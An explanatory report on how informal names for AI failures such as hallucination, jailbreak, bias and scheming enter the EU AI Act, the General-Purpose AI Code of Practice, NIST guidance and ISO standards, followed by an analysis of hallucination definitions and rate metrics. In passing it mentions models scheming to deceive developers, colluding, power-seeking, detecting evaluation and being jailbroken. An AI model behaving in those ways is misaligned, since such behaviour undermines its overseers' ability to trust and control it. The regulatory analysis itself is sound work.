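# How informal names for AI failures, such as hallucination, jailbreak and bias, enter laws, technical standards and court rulings

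## What are these informal names, and what does it mean for one to enter the law?

Researchers, engineers and journalists have given short informal names to the ways artificial intelligence (AI) systems fail. A chatbot that cites a court case that does not exist "hallucinates". A user who writes prompts that get past a model's safeguards has "jailbroken" it. A recruitment program that scores one group of applicants lower without good reason shows "bias", and a model that deceives its developers to pursue some other aim is "scheming". People who write laws, technical standards and judgments now have to deal with the same failures, and each time they must decide whether to adopt the informal word, define it, replace it or do without it.

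Official documents differ in how they name even the most familiar AI failure. In July 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, listed twelve risks of generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and other content, in a volume of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). One is "confabulation", NIST's word for confidently stated false output. The volume mentions "hallucinations" only as a colloquial name. A year later, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by experts, included a tendency to "hallucinate" in its list of model tendencies from which large-scale risks might arise. It kept the popular verb but put it in quotation marks.

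Neither text is a law. NIST wrote its volume for voluntary use, and companies can choose whether to sign the Code. A word's appearance in an official document therefore shows little unless we also know what force that kind of document has and how its drafters used the word.

Engineers use the term "failure mode" for a recognisable way in which a system goes wrong, as distinct from the cause of the failure and the harm it does. When a research tool gives a lawyer a court judgment that does not exist, the invention is the failure mode. The cause is that language models predict likely next words, and a likely-looking citation may not be real. The harm might be a lost case or a penalty for the lawyer, or there might be none if somebody checks.

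Statutes often attach their duties to the harm rather than to the failure mode. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, defines a "serious incident" by its results (the definition is reproduced in AGORA's online archive copy, *EU AI Act*). These are death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The definition applies whether the result came from a hallucination, a jailbreak or a failure that nobody has yet named.

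The informal names also describe different kinds of things. "Jailbreak" refers to something a person does to a model, and the failure is that the safeguards give way. "Scheming" attributes an aim to the model. "Bias" can be a property of the data, the output or a decision based on that output. There is little reason to expect them all to pass into legal language equally well.

### The kinds of text and their legal force

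A word has the most force in an operative provision of a statute, the part that creates a duty, a right or a penalty. A company that breaches the AI Act's prohibitions can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide turnover, according to the summary in Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. For breaches of most other duties, the maximum is 15 million euros or 3%.

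European statutes open with recitals, numbered paragraphs in which the legislature gives its reasons. Recitals do not bind on their own, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles, as the independent guide *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to ban apps that undress people in photographs. Its recital 11 uses the popular name, "nudification" applications, again in quotation marks, but the article that contains the ban does not. That article covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate material of an identifiable person without the person's consent, and providers have to use that description to judge whether an app is legal.

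A legal definition determines what is covered by every duty that uses the defined term, even though it creates no duty itself. For example, an AI system inside a product such as a medical device can count as high-risk, with all the obligations that follow, if it is a "safety component" of the product. In 2026 the European Union judged that the old definition of this phrase risked covering too much, and tied it more closely to systems intended to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. Under the new definition, software that only adds convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone.

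A bill is a proposed statute. It binds nobody, and legislators may change or remove its wording before a vote, but it shows which words they are willing to use.

Committees of experts write technical standards. A standard from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is voluntary unless a statute or a contract makes it compulsory. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested in support of a particular law. Once the EU's Official Journal publishes a reference to it, the standard gives a presumption of conformity, which means authorities take a company that follows it to comply with the legal requirements it covers, unless someone shows otherwise. Harmonised standards are also voluntary, but companies have good reason to build their tests around the vocabulary in them, so a word in a harmonised standard may well affect what companies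 do more than the same word in a recital.

NIST's guidance has no such effect and gains legal weight only where a statute, a regulator or a contract refers to it. EU codes of practice are closer to law because the AI Act provides for them, but the European Union wrote in recital 41 of the amending law that they have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity.

A court ruling binds the parties to the case. In common-law countries such as the United States and England, a higher court's reasoning also binds lower courts on the same point of law. But a judge may use a word just to describe what happened. For example, a judgment about "hallucinated" citations can rest entirely on the old rule that lawyers must not mislead the court.

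### Four ways to treat an informal word

The drafter of a law, standard or ruling can make an informal name a defined term by fixing its meaning for that text. "Deep fake" began as internet slang, and Article 3 of the AI Act now defines it. The term covers images, audio and video made or altered with AI that resemble something real, such as a person, place or event, and would wrongly seem genuine to a viewer or listener. The definition does not include written text, so an invented newspaper article is not a deep fake under the Act, even if readers believe it.

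A drafter can also use a term without defining it, as the European Union did in 2026 with "failure modes". If a company adapts another company's AI system so that it becomes high-risk, the new Article 25(2) requires the original provider to tell the new provider, where relevant, about "known limitations and failure modes". The duty does not apply if the original provider had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The Act does not explain what a failure mode is, though the Commission must issue guidelines on Article 25, which may help. After that, the question is for the courts.

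A substitute term is a more formal word in place of the informal one. NIST's "confabulation" is the plainest case.

A legal text can also describe a failure, or part of it, without using its informal name. Article 15(5) of the AI Act, in the copy that the German data-protection firm DATUREX publishes, requires the protections of a high-risk system to include, where appropriate, measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Some jailbreaks seem to fit this description, but it is less clear that all of them do, since a model that carries out a forbidden request exactly as asked has not obviously made a mistake.

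In these examples, drafters took more care to define the term with less legal effect. NIST closely defined "confabulation" in a non-binding document. The EU legislature left "failure modes" undefined in an operative provision, and in the same amending law made breaches of that provision subject to fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of turnover.

### The EU AI Act and its current timetable

Commentators usually describe the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, as a set of ranked risk tiers, with prohibited practices at the top. The independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* counts ten prohibited practices, two of which the 2026 amendments added.

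The next tier is high-risk systems, which companies may sell if they meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A system can be high-risk because it is used in one of the eight areas listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, education, credit and policing. It is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I and that product needs an assessment by an outside body. The tier below carries transparency duties, such as marking synthetic images and text in machine-readable form. Most remaining systems face few duties under the Act beyond a general requirement that providers and organisations using AI support their staff's understanding of it.

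The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models. It distinguishes these models, which can do many different tasks, from the systems that companies build on them, such as chatbots or recruitment tools. All providers of general-purpose models have transparency and copyright duties under Article 53. Providers of the most advanced models, termed "models with systemic risk" in the Act, must also assess and reduce large-scale risks under Article 55. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are a computer's basic calculations.

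As a result, the same failure mode can fall under different rules depending on where it occurs. When a recruitment tool gives a false account of an applicant, the high-risk rules are relevant. The underlying model's general tendency to produce false statements falls under the rules on models, if it is covered at all.

The Commission's AI Office supervises the models. The 2026 amendments also gave it exclusive supervision of many systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group, as the law firm Orrick explains in its *EU AI Act Update* (2026). National authorities supervise most other systems.

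Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which lawyers call the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026. Its new Article 4a extended the permission to process sensitive personal data in order to detect bias. The regulation's largest effect was to postpone the high-risk duties, which had been due in August 2026 for Annex III and August 2027 for Annex I. The legislature did this because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities. The dates for general-purpose models did not change. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that runs a reference site on the Act, sets them out.

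| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models new to the market |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Two further prohibitions (non-consensual intimate material, child sexual abuse material); marking of synthetic content by generators already on sale before 2 August 2026 |
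| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in the products of Annex I |

In December 2026, Article 15's requirement of "an appropriate level of accuracy" and the duty to pass on known failure modes are law, but no company has to comply with either yet. Many systems will be exempt for longer, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties start to apply to its type is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

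### The Code of Practice

The rules on general-purpose models are short and general, and the Code of Practice describes at length how a provider might meet them. Independent experts drafted it over nine months, with comments from companies and civil society, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its Transparency and Copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the third chapter, Safety and Security, applies only to models with systemic risk. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, according to their statement accompanying *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's web edition of the text.

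The informal names are almost entirely absent from the Code's definitions. The glossary in its Safety and Security chapter defines "deception", "near miss" and even the word "including", but it has no entry for "hallucinate" or "jailbreaking".

The two words have different effects, however, because of where they appear. "Hallucinate" is in an appendix of possible risk sources. Signatories must consider the tendency when they look for systemic risks, but they don't promise there to reduce it. "Jailbreaking" is in one of the commitments, Measure 5.1. Signatories promise safety measures "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and jailbreaking is one of two examples of such pressure. A developer that signs therefore promises to withstand jailbreaks sufficiently well, although there is no agreed definition of a jailbreak.

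By September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

A signatory can show that it complies with the Act by showing that it adheres to the Code. The European Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose, and the Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods would give them. According to the Code's opening objectives, however, adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", so the AI Office could in principle find that a signatory that followed the Code had still broken the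 law.

Companies that do not sign the Code have the same legal duties and must prove compliance in some other way, as xAI must for transparency and copyright. Fines are for breaching the Act, not the Code. For providers of general-purpose models, they can reach 15 million euros or 3% of turnover.

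## By what steps does a word get from research papers into an official text?

The experts who wrote the Code of Practice published three drafts before the final version, with notes on many of their changes, so readers can see when a word was added or removed, and sometimes why. Standards committees make less of their drafting history public.

Dates alone are weak evidence of how a word reached an official text. If a word appears in a research paper in 2023 and in a regulation in 2025, the drafters may have taken it from the paper, from a newspaper or from ordinary speech. A citation, a drafter's explanation or a definition that repeats unusual phrasing would be better evidence. Such evidence exists for some words, but for others the documents establish only the order of events.

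### Researchers as drafters

The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 chairs and vice-chairs to write the Code. More than 1,000 other people from industry, universities, civil society and governments contributed through workshops and written comments, as Soder and Prović report in *From Code to Compliance* (2025). The 13 included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, who chaired the group on technical safeguards. Some researchers who studied AI risks were therefore also choosing the Code's words.

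Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2025) named their source in one case. In the glossary of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they quoted the definition of "fully open" models from the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, a research review that Bengio had also chaired, and added that their definition of "open-weight" matched the report's. The final glossary contains neither entry.

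The record is less complete for the names of failures. Most of these names appear in the Code's list of model tendencies, or "propensities". The European Commission published the first draft on 14 November 2024. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) followed on 19 December, the third draft on 11 March 2025 and the final text on 10 July. The main entries changed as follows.

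| Tendency | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False output | Confabulation | Tendency to "hallucinate" | Tendency to "hallucinate" | Tendency to "hallucinate", to produce misinformation, or to obscure sources of information |
| Deception | Tendency to deceive | Tendency to "deceive" | Using capabilities harmfully, e.g. to manipulate or deceive | As in the third draft |
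| Bias | Bias | Discriminatory bias | Discriminatory bias | Discriminatory bias |
| Pursuit of its own goals | "Goal-pursuing", "power-seeking" | "Goal-pursuing", "power-seeking" | "Goal-pursuing", "power-seeking" | "Goal-pursuing", "power-seeking" |
| Working with other models against people's wishes | "Colluding" | "Colluding" | "Colluding" | "Colluding" |
| Disregard for the law | (absent) | Lawlessness | Lawlessness | Lawlessness |

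The drafters first used "confabulation", NIST's substitute term, but replaced it with the informal word five weeks later. Their note on this part of the second draft deals with other changes, and the reason for this one is not clear from the documents. Participants may have found "confabulation" obscure, or the drafters may simply have wanted a verb to follow "tendency to".

The second draft put quotation marks around "deceive". The third draft removed them and added a glossary entry for "deception", which defined it mainly by its effect, the production of false beliefs in other people. "Hallucinate", "colluding" and "power-seeking" were never defined and kept their quotation marks to the end. The drafters probably used the marks to avoid attributing a mind to the model, and no longer needed them once they had defined the word by what the model does.

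The drafters also widened the entry on false output in the final version. A signatory looking for risks should now consider whether a model hides where its information came from, even if the information is correct. "Hallucinate" is now one item in a broader group of problems with information, and again there is no published reason for the wording.

The change from "bias" to "discriminatory bias" narrowed the entry, since a model can have a systematic error that disadvantages nobody in particular. In a related change, the third draft removed large-scale discrimination from the list of systemic risks that signatories would always have to assess. The first two drafts had treated it as a systemic risk in its own right. The drafters explained in the third draft that other parts of the AI Act or other laws dealt better with some of the serious risks they had considered. Discrimination was the only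 risk removed from the list, so the explanation must refer to it.

"Lawlessness" appeared in December 2024, already defined as acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties that a person in a similar position would have. The definition uses legal phrasing, and the term seems to have come more from legal thinking about AI than from engineering.

Some names disappeared between drafts while the idea behind them stayed. The first draft's list of dangerous capabilities included "situational awareness", AI researchers' term for a model's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in. The second draft replaced this with "self-reasoning". By the third draft, the explanation of "self-reasoning" covered a model's ability to know whether someone is evaluating it, which researchers would recognise as a standard example of situational awareness.

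None of the four lists of risk sources includes "jailbreak", although the final Code uses "jailbreaking" in Measure 5.1. The lists describe the problem instead of naming it. The first two drafts refer to the "potential to remove guardrails", and the later versions to "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails". These descriptions also cover a wider range of actions, because somebody with a copy of a model can remove its safeguards by retraining it rather than by writing a clever prompt.

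The drafters could take their vocabulary from AI companies as well as from research. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and took part in the consultation, suspected that the first draft's risk categories followed the safety frameworks of a few large developers. In *EU AI Act: Systemic Risks in the First CoP Draft Comments* (2024), it argued that this was a sensible way to reach agreement, since those companies had already said they would work on these topics, but that it disadvantaged smaller developers and outside researchers, who had other concerns.

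Hugging Face inferred this from the resemblance between the documents, and it had an interest in the outcome. The second draft gives the inference some support. Its drafters listed the considerations they had used to select risks, including whether major international frameworks already recognised a risk and whether existing work by developers, scientists or others had shown that people could assess it. These tests favour risks that have already been written about, which usually have names.

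### Standards committees

ISO writes its AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), so the standards' numbers begin with "ISO/IEC". The members of both organisations are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany. Experts from these bodies draft a text in a working group, and it then goes through several rounds of comment and voting. The table shows the main stages for a standard on AI security and for an amendment that adds generative AI to ISO's AI vocabulary.

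| Stage | What happens | ISO/IEC 27090 (AI security) | ISO/IEC 22989, Amendment 1 (vocabulary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Experts begin writing | 2022 | Under way by April 2024 |
| Committee draft | The committee's members comment | Closed 21 March 2024 | No date available |
| Draft standard | National bodies vote and send comments | Vote closed 10 July 2025 | Vote from 25 August to 17 November 2025 |
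| Final draft | National bodies vote on a nearly finished text | 12 March 2026 | Not reached by May 2026 |
| Publication | The text becomes a standard | 14 October 2026 | European version due 17 March 2027 |

The security standard took about four years. *AI security standard 27090* (2026), a commentary on the site ISO27001security, puts the normal time for an ISO standard at three years or more. The working group began in the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the technology changed a great deal while the committee was writing.

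"Failures" was one of the words that changed as ISO/IEC drafted its standard on AI security threats. ISO/IEC (2024) described the committee draft as covering "security threats and failures" in AI systems. The next stage, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for addressing security threats and compromises to artificial intelligence systems* (2025), used "compromises" instead, and the published standard, *Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (2026), kept that word. In security work, a compromise normally results from a successful attack, whereas a system can fail without any attacker.

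The new word fits the text better. ISO27001security complained that the final draft was mostly about deliberate attacks and gave too little attention to accidental problems such as design flaws and bugs. The public catalogue entries give the new title and scope but not the reason for them, so the committee may have narrowed its subject or corrected a description that had always been too broad. Either way, a company that wants guidance on failures without an attacker will have to look elsewhere.

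Other standards can refer to the definitions in the vocabulary standard, so a term that enters it can spread without further debate. ISO published the original in July 2022, four months before the release of ChatGPT, and it needed an update for generative AI. The draft update, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 1* (2025), defines "large language model", "prompt" and other terms. "Hallucinations" appears in an explanatory passage but not among the new definitions.

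Voting lasted twelve weeks. According to the draft's cover, the text can still change, and nobody may refer to it as an International Standard before publication. In May 2026, six months after the vote, the Serbian standards institute's catalogue still listed the amendment's ISO stage as "close of voting". The date of 17 March 2027 applies to the European version and may change.

The committee registered a second amendment to the vocabulary on 26 October 2025, three weeks before the vote on the first one closed. The second amendment's title does not indicate its subject, but the timing suggests that the committee already expected to need more changes.

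This pace helps explain why the EU used a code of practice for general-purpose models. Soder and Prović point out that European standards bodies would normally have supplied the technical detail, but they can take years, and the legal duties were due to start in August 2025. They also argue that participation fees can keep smaller organisations out of standards work. The Code's drafters went from a first draft to a final text in eight months, and the preamble to their third draft said the Code could serve until a harmonised standard was ready. If so, the people writing that standard will start with a vocabulary that 13 people settled quickly, and companies will already have built their procedures around it.

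### Public comment

The drafters of the Code received 427 submissions before they began writing, another 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. With so many comments, it is usually impossible to trace a change to any one of them, though the term "loss of control" is a partial exception.

The first draft used the name "loss of control" for the risk that people might be unable to control powerful autonomous models. On 12 December 2024, Hugging Face published an objection calling loss of control "a speculative notion without a clear definition". A week later, the second draft called the risk "loss of human oversight". The objection may have prompted the change, but Hugging Face had objected to the idea more than to the label, and the drafters did not explain the new name.

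In March 2025 they changed it back, this time explaining that stakeholders had told them the original label was clearer. Here the record does show that public comment decided which name an official text would use. The final Code also describes the risk more precisely, as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. That description addresses part of Hugging Face's complaint, although there is no direct evidence that the complaint prompted it.

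The second draft matched another of Hugging Face's objections more closely. The first draft had listed the use of models to automate AI research as a systemic risk. Hugging Face replied that this was not a risk in itself and at most contributed to other risks. The second draft no longer listed it as a separate risk, and the drafters said they had clarified that "model capabilities are not risks in themselves". The reasoning is similar enough that comments of this kind probably had an effect, but others may have made the same point, and the drafters did not name anyone.

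NIST also asked for comments on the April 2024 draft of its generative AI volume. In the final volume, published in July 2024, NIST notes that "some commenters" considered "hallucination" and "fabrication" anthropomorphic, meaning that the words attribute human characteristics to a machine. NIST treats attributing such characteristics as a risk in itself, because people may misunderstand what the system is.

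The sentence is good evidence that NIST received comments about terminology and took them seriously enough to report them. It is weaker evidence that the comments caused NIST to write "confabulation", because it does not identify the commenters or give the date of their remarks, and they may have been supporting a choice NIST had already made.

### Copying from one document to another

A definition is much easier to trace when it is repeated almost word for word. HITRUST, a US organisation that certifies companies' information security, has requirements for AI systems and a description of the threats those requirements are meant to address. Its entry on confabulation begins with the "production of confidently stated but incorrect content" and ends with users or developers who "may be misled or deceived". NIST's definition has "erroneous or false" instead of "incorrect" and mentions only users,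 but the two are otherwise almost the same, and HITRUST cites the NIST volume.

HITRUST said it preferred "confabulation" because confabulation is almost always unwanted, whereas hallucination is often a useful feature of systems that work with probabilities. Some publications it cites on the same threat use other names. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's has a heading on "generative AI hallucinations". The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, covers the threat under "model failure/malfunctioning", and OWASP, a software-security foundation, put it under "overreliance" in 2023.

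HITRUST cites NIST, states its reason and uses nearly identical wording, so there is little doubt that it took the definition from NIST. It also put the definition to a new use by linking it to requirements such as threat modelling, an inventory of AI systems and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. A company that wants HITRUST's certificate has to meet the requirements that apply to it, and a customer can make the certificate a condition of a contract. NIST's word can therefore affect a company's obligations even if no legislature has adopted it.

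Standards bodies copy definitions openly, under set rules. The draft vocabulary amendment takes its definition of "probability distribution" from an older ISO standard and cites the entry number. Whole standards also pass from international to European and national bodies. National bodies voted on the amendment in parallel at ISO and at CEN, the European standards committee. The Slovenian standards institute issued the draft as identical to the European version, and DIN (2025) has had a project to adopt it in Germany since May 2024. If ISO changes a definition, the new wording will reach these national catalogues without a separate discussion of each word.

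CEN and CENELEC's joint committee on AI is responsible for the European version of the ISO vocabulary and is also writing the standards meant to support the AI Act. Its experts will therefore know the vocabulary well and are likely to borrow from it, though this does not prove that any particular term was borrowed. The vocabulary's adoption as a European standard does not by itself give a company a presumption of conformity with the Act.

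The Code takes some of its definitions from the AI Act. Where the *Safety & Security Chapter* uses a term defined in Article 3 of the Act, the Act's meaning overrides any other reading. The chapter therefore uses "serious incident" without repeating the definition. After stakeholders asked for clearer deadlines, the drafters also adapted Article 73, which covers the reporting of serious incidents by providers of high-risk systems, for the most advanced general-purpose models.

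This method does not work for "hallucinate" or "jailbreaking", because Article 3 defines neither. Their meaning in the Code depends on general usage and on how the AI Office interprets them.

### News coverage and public alarm

The influence of the press is the hardest to document. Journalists made several of these words familiar, and legislators read the news, but a drafter doesn't need to say where a familiar word came from. A committee's analysis of a bill or a statement by its sponsor can show the connection by citing a press report, but that report may explain why the bill exists and not why its drafters chose a particular word.

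The origin of "nudification", for example, is hard to trace from the legal text. The EU's 2026 amending law puts the word in quotation marks, which suggests that the legislature regarded it as somebody else's. The marks do not show whether it came from journalists, campaigners or the companies that sold the apps.

In their notes on the Code's lists of risks, the drafters cited stakeholder feedback and the scope of the AI Act, but no news stories. News can still reach drafters through commenters. In July 2024, a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. In its comments, Hugging Face cited the outage as an example of the large accidental failures it thought the first draft neglected.

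The second draft's list of additional risks included "single points of failures" that could arise when many systems rely on a few models. The drafters gave no source for the phrase. It fits the CrowdStrike outage well and appeared a week after Hugging Face published its comments, but engineers had used "single point of failure" for decades, and the first draft had already mentioned major accidents. By March 2025 the drafters had removed the phrase, leaving only the more general "major accidents" and "critical infrastructure".

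## Where did "hallucination" come from, and why does NIST write "confabulation"?

Computer-vision researchers used "hallucination" to describe a useful technique long before ChatGPT. In 2000, Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University published "Hallucinating Faces", a method for enlarging small, blurred pictures of people. A face only a few pixels wide does not contain enough information for a sharp portrait, so their program added plausible detail based on what it had learned from clear photographs of faces. The program was designed to invent this detail, which might not match the person's real features.

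The same field later used the word for an error as well. According to LIMSWiki's *Hallucination (artificial intelligence)*, researchers applied it when a program detected nonexistent objects in an image that someone had altered to fool the program.

In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), Liu, Gangal and colleagues trace the use of "hallucination" for text to 2019 research on machine translation. A slight change to a sentence could make a translation program produce fluent text unrelated to the original. Anyone who read both languages could spot the failure by comparing the two texts.

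Researchers working on automatic summaries kept this comparison but made it stricter. By 2020, they counted a summary as hallucinated if any part of it had no support in the source document, even if that part was true. Suppose a program summarises a news report about a flood and correctly adds that the river is 300 kilometres long. If the report does not give that length, the addition is a hallucination in this sense.

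The standard definition in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) still depended on a source, covering generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". The survey justified borrowing the word from psychology on the grounds that a hallucination is an unreal perception that feels real, and hallucinated text likewise seems fluent and well grounded, so a reader may not notice at first that anything is wrong.

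Chatbots often answer without a source document, which made the old comparison between output and source hard to apply. When Meta released its chatbot BlenderBot 2 in July 2021, it warned that the system was prone to hallucinations, which it defined as "confident statements that are not true". After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, The New York Times and many other news outlets began using the word for false answers from chatbots. The Cambridge Dictionary added the AI sense in 2023, as LIMSWiki notes. By 2024, when NIST and the drafters of the Code of Practice were choosing their terms, most of the public probably knew only this AI sense of the word.

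Researchers have since extended the word to AI agents, which take actions as well as write text. Liu and colleagues describe a test in which an action counts as a hallucination if it does not fit the agent's instructions, its earlier steps or its surroundings.

### A given source or the real world

Most of these uses compare a model's output either with a supplied source or with the facts of the world. Researchers who work with sources also distinguish "intrinsic" hallucinations, which contradict the source, from "extrinsic" ones, which cannot be confirmed or refuted from the source. In an example by Liu and colleagues, an invented company, TechCorp, reports revenue of 2.1 billion dollars when analysts had expected 2.3 billion. A summary stating that TechCorp beat expectations contains an intrinsic hallucination. Adding the number of TechCorp's employees, which the report does not give, would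 be an extrinsic hallucination even if the number were right.

Whether an answer counts as a hallucination can depend on whether it is compared with the source text or with facts about the world. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that receives a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When a user asks where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies general question answering might not, because it is true.

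Liu and colleagues propose a single definition of hallucination that requires evaluators to specify a reference world (the facts that count as true), the part of that world available to the model, and a rule for conflicts between sources. Each factual claim in the output is then true, false or unknown. In a simplified form of their notation, the output for an input x is a hallucination if it contains at least one claim c for which T(x, c) = false, where the chosen world and conflict rule determine the truth function T. The answer about Holmes is a hallucination if the passage about Baker Street has priority, but not if real-world facts do.

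A claim whose status is unknown does not count as a hallucination under this definition. The claim about TechCorp's number of employees would therefore not count, unless the evaluator treated the report as a complete account of the facts and anything missing from it as false. Evaluators can still disagree about such choices, but readers can see which ones they made. Liu and colleagues point out that without that information, it is hard to know what a claim to have reduced hallucinations by 40% means.

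### How researchers use the word

Published research often leaves these choices unstated. In *AI Hallucinations* (2024), Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta searched fourteen databases for papers that defined the term and found no consistent use. The same year, Pranav Narayanan Venkit and colleagues audited 103 publications on language processing and surveyed 171 practitioners. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), they also found that definitions varied, and that researchers' definitions differed from what affected users experienced.

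The audit in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) also found that the proportion of papers defining "hallucination" had fallen steadily since 2021, and that about 40% of the people surveyed preferred "fabrication". The proportion may have fallen because people rarely define a word they think everybody knows. "Hallucination" seems to have become familiar before researchers had agreed on its meaning.

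Kim and colleagues then did their own audit of 91 papers on text-based models from five major AI conferences between 2021 and 2025, all with "hallucination" in the title. Only 35% defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. The others used definitions that could also include an answer such as "I am not sure, but maybe 1912". Kim and colleagues think such an answer should not count, because the reader can see that it needs checking.

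Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 first authors of such papers. Of these, 23 agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. The survey is weaker evidence than the count of papers, because it was small and Kim and colleagues were themselves arguing for the distinction.

The distinction affects which products appear to work. When Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 recent methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations, the detection methods flagged openly uncertain answers more often than confidently wrong ones. A company that buys a "hallucination detector" may therefore get warnings mainly about answers that already express uncertainty.

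### What a hallucination rate measures

Even when evaluators agree on which answers are wrong, they can calculate the rate differently. Suppose two models are each asked 100 factual questions and may decline to answer. The "error rate" in the table is the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. The "guessing rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined.

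| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 70 | 40 |
| Wrong | 15 | 20 |
| Declined | 15 | 40 |
| Error rate | 15% | 20% |
| Guessing rate | 15 of 30, or 50% | 20 of 60, or 33% |

Model A has the better error rate and model B the better guessing rate, so either could come first in a table headed "hallucination rate". If a hospital's contract required a hallucination rate below 40%, both models would pass if that meant the error rate, but model A would fail if it meant the guessing rate.

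The error rate indicates roughly how many mistakes users will see if they ask questions like those in the test. The guessing rate is more useful if their questions are much harder. Given 100 questions that neither model could answer correctly, and with their guessing rates unchanged, A would give about 50 wrong answers and B about 33.

The guessing rate can also rise when a model improves. If model A learned to answer ten of the questions it had declined, it would have 80 right answers, 15 wrong ones and five refusals. Its guessing rate would rise from 50% to 75%, even though it made no new mistakes.

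The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis calls the guessing rate the "hallucination rate". In the current version of its test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the firm divides the number of incorrect answers by the total number of incorrect answers, partial answers and questions not attempted. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, it argued that ordinary tests encourage guessing because they penalize a wrong answer no more than declining to answer.

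*AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper on the test, describes the rate as the proportion of incorrect guesses when a model does not know the answer. This description is approximate, because a wrong answer does not prove that the model lacked the fact. Kim and colleagues found that models could answer some questions correctly after rewording that added no information.

Around the start of November 2026, the lowest hallucination rates on the test were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+. Artificial Analysis ranks accuracy separately. On 17 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second for accuracy, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

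The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which can be used to calculate error rates. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54. If r is its percentage of right answers, then r − 0.11 × (100 − r) = 54, so r is about 59 and the error rate is about 5%. In the table, "about" marks this error rate and three others calculated similarly. The 2025 figures come from an earlier set of questions, so they cannot be compared with the 2026 figures.

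| Model | Right | Error rate | Guessing rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 68% | about 22% | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (2026) | about 59% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 54% | about 40% | 88% | 13 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 40% | about 39% | 64% | 1 |

Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers of any model on the firm's list at the time, but it also gave more than four times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon. The two models from 2025 gave almost the same number of wrong answers. Their published hallucination rates were still 24 points apart, mostly because they differed in how many questions they answered correctly or declined.

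A low rate does not show that a model knows much either, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest rate, 1%, on the previous version of the test.

*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article on the site of the education company DeepLearning.AI, confused the two measures. It described the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, but it gave Gemini 3 Pro 54% for accuracy and 88% for hallucination. Those figures can't both be shares of all the questions, because they add up to 142%. The Decoder, a news site about AI, correctly explained that a high rate indicates overconfidence, not ignorance.

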